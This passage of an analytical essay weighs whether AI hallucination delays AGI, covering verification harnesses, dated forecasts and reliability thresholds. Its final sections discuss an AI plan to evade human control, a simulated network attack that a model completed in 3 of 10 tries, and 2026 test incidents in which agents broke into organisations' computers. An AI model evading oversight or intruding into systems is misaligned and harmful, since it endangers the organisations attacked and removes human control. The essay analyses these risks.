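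Checking an answer against something outside it avoids this problem. Software developers write tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a model writes code that calls a function that doesn't exist, the program crashes when a test reaches that line, however confident the model was and however many copies of it agreed. The model can then read the error message and try again. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of, so a program can pass them all and still mishandle others, such as a customer name with an apostrophe.

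In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It rejects the proof if any step fails. A model's hallucination rate therefore affects how many attempts a proof takes, but not whether to believe a proof that passes. If each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of being valid, 200 independent attempts give a 98% chance of at least one valid proof, and the checker will find it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

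OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) shows both the strength of this method and its limits. The company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that the results without a formal proof could contain errors. The same model wrote both kinds, but someone has to go through an unchecked proof line by line before a reader can rely on it as they would on a checked one. The method does nothing to reduce the danger of hallucination in the unchecked manuscripts, and the danger is greater than usual because few people are competent to find the mistakes.

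An imperfect check is much less useful when most attempts are wrong. The check in the earlier example missed 5% of errors, which was good enough for an agent that erred on 1% of steps. If a model is right only once in 50 attempts, then of every 1,000 attempts, 20 are right and pass the same check, but 49 of the 980 wrong ones also pass. About 71% of the accepted answers are therefore wrong. Difficult problems need a stricter check than easy ones, and repeated attempts make a lax check dangerous because each attempt is another chance to produce an error that the check misses.

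### Who gets the credit for the harness

Most of these checks are part of the harness, the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and retries. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a May 2026 post about the Mythos result, Marcus wrote that much of the recent advance probably came from code interpreters, verification and harnesses. He called this "yet another vindication of neurosymbolic AI", the approach he advocates. He also objected that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the central problem. He is right on this second point, as the 80% figures show.

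There is good evidence that harnesses matter. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, which had more than 500,000 lines. Infobae cites an estimate by two universities that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. Infobae also reports that in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 63.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a minimal harness and 99.1% with one adapted to its memory features.

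The models also improved. With the same minimal harness, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 81.2% in November. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in July that his team deletes instructions and code with each new model because the model no longer needs them. He said most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, handles security, permissions and automatic checks. If the systems' reasoning came from the harness, we would expect the harness to grow as they became more capable.

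Whether all this counts as neurosymbolic AI depends on how broadly the term is defined. Infobae gives the example of an assistant that handles refunds. A prompt telling it never to refund more than $500 will sometimes fail, but a limit in the payment software can't. That limit is a symbolic rule, and it works as Marcus has always said rules do. But he argued earlier, in *The Algebraic Mind*, that a mind needs symbols to represent the world and reason about it, whereas a spending limit mainly restricts what the assistant can do. Marcus seems to recognize the difference, since he also dismisses these additions as patches and says the field has to start again from scratch. He can't easily claim both that harnesses prove him right and that they are a dead end.

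Whether the neural network or the conventional software around it deserves the credit makes little difference to when AGI might arrive, because forecasts of AGI are about what whole systems can do. If conventional software catches most of a model's errors, that is a reason to expect AGI sooner. Marcus's best reply is that these checks work only where software can determine whether an answer is correct.

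### Work without a cheap check

METR's latest results support that reply. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

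No program can test whether a research plan is good. Finding out may require spending six months on it, and even then, people may disagree about what went wrong. The same is true of business strategies and hiring decisions. This affects training as well as use, because reinforcement learning has worked best on tasks such as coding, where software can score each attempt automatically and a lab can have a model practice a million problems overnight.

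Much professional work combines parts that are easy to check with parts that are not. Software can easily look up whether a case cited in a legal brief exists, which catches the most notorious kind of hallucination. Checking whether the case supports the point takes a lawyer, or another model that may misread it in the same way. Whether the argument will persuade a judge is a matter of opinion until the judge has ruled. A harness can therefore make a brief look more trustworthy by removing the most embarrassing errors, while leaving the subtler ones.

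TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's researchers have seen agents produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. Such errors can accumulate much as LeCun described, because later steps build on mistakes nobody has noticed. How much this delays AGI depends on how much of people's work is like writing code with good tests and how much is like choosing what to build.

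## What the argument implies for forecasts and for danger

People on both sides of this dispute have predicted dates, some of which have passed. Neither side's record settles when AGI will arrive, partly because the forecasters often left their terms vague.

### Promises that hallucination would end

In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, wrote on X that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* reports that Marcus offered to bet Suleyman $25,000, then complained that Suleyman had defined "largely eliminated" as a model that "still goofs 20% of the time". Marcus is our only source for that definition.

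Suleyman's forecast was wrong if we read its words in their ordinary sense. GPT-5 still got about half of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong in November 2025. Nobody can score the forecast under the 20% definition, because Suleyman didn't specify the questions. Everyday questions are much easier than those in AA-Omniscience, and a model might already have met a 20% standard on them the day he made the prediction.

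Crovitz predicted that 2024 would be the year when models "begin to stop" making things up. He is co-chief executive of NewsGuard, which licenses its ratings of news sources to Microsoft, and he reasoned that companies and governments would insist on trustworthy output. They did have reason to, but benchmarks and customers also rewarded confident guesses. The headline of Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (April 2024) attributes that prediction to a former Google researcher. Exactly a year later, OpenAI released o3, which hallucinated on PersonQA about twice as often as o1.

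In March 2024, Jensen Huang reportedly called hallucination solvable, a weaker claim than the one he is sometimes remembered as making, that it is easy to solve. He proposed making the model look things up before it answers. "The AI shouldn't just answer; it should do research first", he said, as quoted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2024). Digital Watch's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI hallucinations are solvable* adds that he wanted models to admit when they don't know.

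Huang gave no date, so his claim could not be tested against a deadline. Developers adopted the method widely, but it didn't end hallucination. By that November, he expected the industry to need several more years, as Rusanov (2024) reports in *NVIDIA CEO tells when AI will stop «hallucinating»*. That forecast has held up so far.

The best-known forecast in the other direction came from the linguist Emily Bender, who told the Associated Press in August 2023 that "This isn't fixable" (O'Brien, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will*, 2023). She has been right so far, though later evidence could only refute her claim, not confirm it. Her remark prompted a play-money prediction market, Manifold's *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?*, where traders put the chance at 8% in November 2025. By February 2026, they put the chance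 at 40% in a second market, *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?*. The person who set up the markets decides what counts as "fixed", so the 40% partly reflects traders' guesses about his standards.

### Marcus's dated predictions

Marcus has done better, especially against Elon Musk. In 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk over the future of AI in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong about*. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year". Marcus publicly disagreed, and *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* recounts how an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025.

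*25 AI Predictions for 2025* sorts Marcus's forecasts by confidence. He was highly confident that there would be no AGI that year, that hallucinations and a lack of reliability would "continue to haunt generative AI", and that agents would be far from reliable except perhaps in very narrow uses. He later judged sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions correct. Although he graded them himself, his verdicts on AGI and hallucination are hard to dispute.

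They were also fairly safe predictions. "Continue to haunt" has no threshold, so almost any remaining errors would have made it come true. He was less successful with predictions that could more easily have failed. In his review of 2024, he admits that he was "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round.

*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, by davegoldblatt, attempted an outside check by scoring 2,218 of his claims from 474 posts against the evidence as of March 2026. It found that his specific technical criticisms held up best. But a reader pointed out in the discussion on frontpage that language models did the scoring and no person verified it. The compiler conceded that using a language model to judge claims about language models is circular. Another reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that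 a true claim would count for less when Marcus used it to support a false one.

A successful prediction favors one theory over another only if the other theory predicted something else. Suleyman and Musk did predict something else, and they were wrong. But many people who expect AGI soon also expect it to make silly mistakes. OpenAI's Greg Brockman said in spring 2026 that AGI would come within a couple of years and was "still going to be jagged", according to Buntz's *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI* (2026). Both Brockman and Marcus would have expected hallucination to persist through 2025, so its persistence is very little evidence about which of them is right.

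Marcus's prediction that is still open is more informative. He wrote in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)", a forecast that runs until the end of 2027. Huang has already declared that AGI is here, but his definitions have varied. In 2024 he meant a program that did very well on a set of tests, perhaps 8% better than most people. In spring 2026, Buntz reports, he meant an agent that could build a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars, and he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. An agent could fail on almost every attempt and still meet the second definition if one app succeeded.

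Marcus also predicted that his forecasts for 2026 would be less accurate than those for 2025, because research had become more varied and so more likely to make real progress. Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* includes his prediction that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029, with a note that other architectures may do better. If he is right that the leading products are already hybrids, that prediction could come true and matter little to the people who use them.

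A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, makes a longer-range forecast and cites everyday errors as evidence, such as a model failing to recognize that an event in 2025 can't have caused one in 2024. The post also cites low scores on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, puzzles meant to be easy for people. Those scores are now much weaker evidence, since systems do well even on the third version. The forecast may still be right, but it now depends more on the everyday errors.

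### The success rate that forecasters require

Many forecasts now specify a success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, used 80% in its 2026 questions about what AI will be able to do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, also used 80% when it extrapolated the length of software tasks that models can complete. The two groups' forecast dates are still far apart.

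In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. Both figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The experts' figures therefore imply, very roughly, a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, forecast AGI in 2027, but one of its creators has since moved the date back, as Marcus notes in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Even a delay of several years would leave that forecast well over a decade earlier than either median.

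Requiring a higher success rate would delay a forecast date. The table estimates the delay as the time between models reaching a given task length at 50% success and reaching the same length at the higher rate. It assumes that task length at every success rate keeps doubling every 4.25 months, the midpoint of the 4 to 4.5 months given in the AI Futures Project's April 2026 update. The first estimate uses Ord's constant failure rate. The second extends the curve that METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon was about a fourteenth of its 50% horizon.

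| Required success rate | Delay with a constant failure rate | Delay on METR's curve for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 months | 16 months |
| 99% | 26 months | 4.5 years |
| 99.9% | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |

The last two rows extrapolate well beyond what METR can measure. They still suggest that, at the current pace, someone who requires 99% reliability instead of 80% should expect to wait roughly 1.5 to 3 years longer. That delay matters to anyone planning for 2028, but it can't explain most of the gap between the 2027 and 2050 forecasts. None of that gap comes directly from the 80% figure, since both groups use it.

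Much of the difference between the forecasts probably comes from their milestones. The institute's definition of AGI requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so a single profession where AI falls short can delay the date. The definition also requires reliability, since a system that outperforms nine out of ten pharmacists has to be about as careful as a good pharmacist. The AI Futures Project's first major milestone is a superhuman coder, a system that can do the work of a leading AI company's best engineers faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Coding is unusually easy to check. The project then expects such systems to speed up AI research itself, so that the remaining milestones follow quickly. Someone who doubts that speedup will forecast a much later date for AGI even if they agree about the coder.

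The required success rate matters far more if progress slows. With a doubling time of two years, going from 80% to 99.9% would take between about 15 and 30 years on the same two estimates. Critics who expect both a strict standard and a slowdown can therefore reach a date around 2050 without assuming anything is impossible. But hallucination is evidence mainly about the standard, so they need other evidence for the slowdown. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

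### Whether unreliable systems are less dangerous

The unreliability that makes a system unfit to write a legal brief could also limit the threat it poses. A plan to seize power or evade human control for months would have many stages, people would be working against it, and one visible mistake could end it. In KPBS's *Could AI really lead to the end of humanity?*, Stuart Geiger, who works on AI and data ethics at the University of California San Diego, says doomsday scenarios depend on AI becoming superhuman, while people who work with it every day see the mistakes it makes.

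The protection is much weaker when one success is enough. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had completed a simulated attack on a network in 3 of 10 attempts. As an employee, a system that fails 70% of the time would not last a week. For an attacker who can try again, and whose attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

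If a plan instead needed all five attacks to succeed, its chance of success would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. The same unreliable model that is a serious threat in the first case would then be close to harmless.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance of at least one success in five tries anywhere from 29% to over 99%. This calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, though luck evidently played some part, since the same simulation produced both successes and failures. A real attacker's failed attempt may also alert the defenders, but the attacker can move on to a different target.

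Hacking results are also easy to check, since a stolen password either opens the account or doesn't. Hallucination therefore does little to hinder a model that invents ten passwords but also finds a real one. Unreliability should offer more protection where each attempt is slow and expensive and only an expert can tell whether it worked.

### Authority given to systems that err

Errors can also be the source of the danger. Random Lengths News' *The Danger Isn’t That AI Is Too Smart—It’s That It’s Stupid* (2026) starts from the critics' premise that these systems aren't intelligent and argues that letting them make important decisions is therefore reckless. It describes a con artist who claimed to play for the San Francisco 49ers and had spread the claim across the internet. When victims checked with a search engine, its AI confirmed the story. Geiger's example is a nuclear plant operator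 who points a phone at the control panel and asks a chatbot what is happening.

This kind of danger doesn't necessarily shrink as models improve. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors, so 0.5% of final decisions are wrong. If a better model is wrong in only 1% of cases and the reviewer stops checking as a result, 1% of final decisions are wrong. That is twice as many wrong decisions, even though the model's error rate fell by four fifths. Stopping the checks may be sensible if the time saved is worth more than the extra mistakes, but it wouldn't be in a nuclear plant.

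Marcus has never taken his doubts about AGI to mean that AI is safe. In the same list in which he ruled out AGI in 2025, he predicted with low confidence that generative AI might play an important part in a large-scale cyberattack. In his 2025 Royal Society lecture, he complained of AI-generated wiring diagrams that "might actually kill people if they took them seriously". On 29 September 2026, the day technology executives met President Trump, he argued that self-regulation was not enough, according to PBS News. A week later he warned that AI would cost lives and called for more regulation, as Moriarty reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

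In several incidents in 2026, AI agents broke into real organizations' computers during tests. These incidents support his view that a system can do damage without being an AGI. They are also evidence against dismissing the systems as incompetent, but they don't show that AGI is close, because breaking into computers doesn't require a high level of general intelligence.

Marcus's earliest proposal in this dispute doesn't depend on either question. In the 2023 exchange with Suleyman, he said that if making things up 20% of the time was the best the companies could do, the law should hold them responsible for all their errors. Such a rule would cover the invented football player and the wiring diagram. It would do less about an attacker for whom a 30% success rate is enough.
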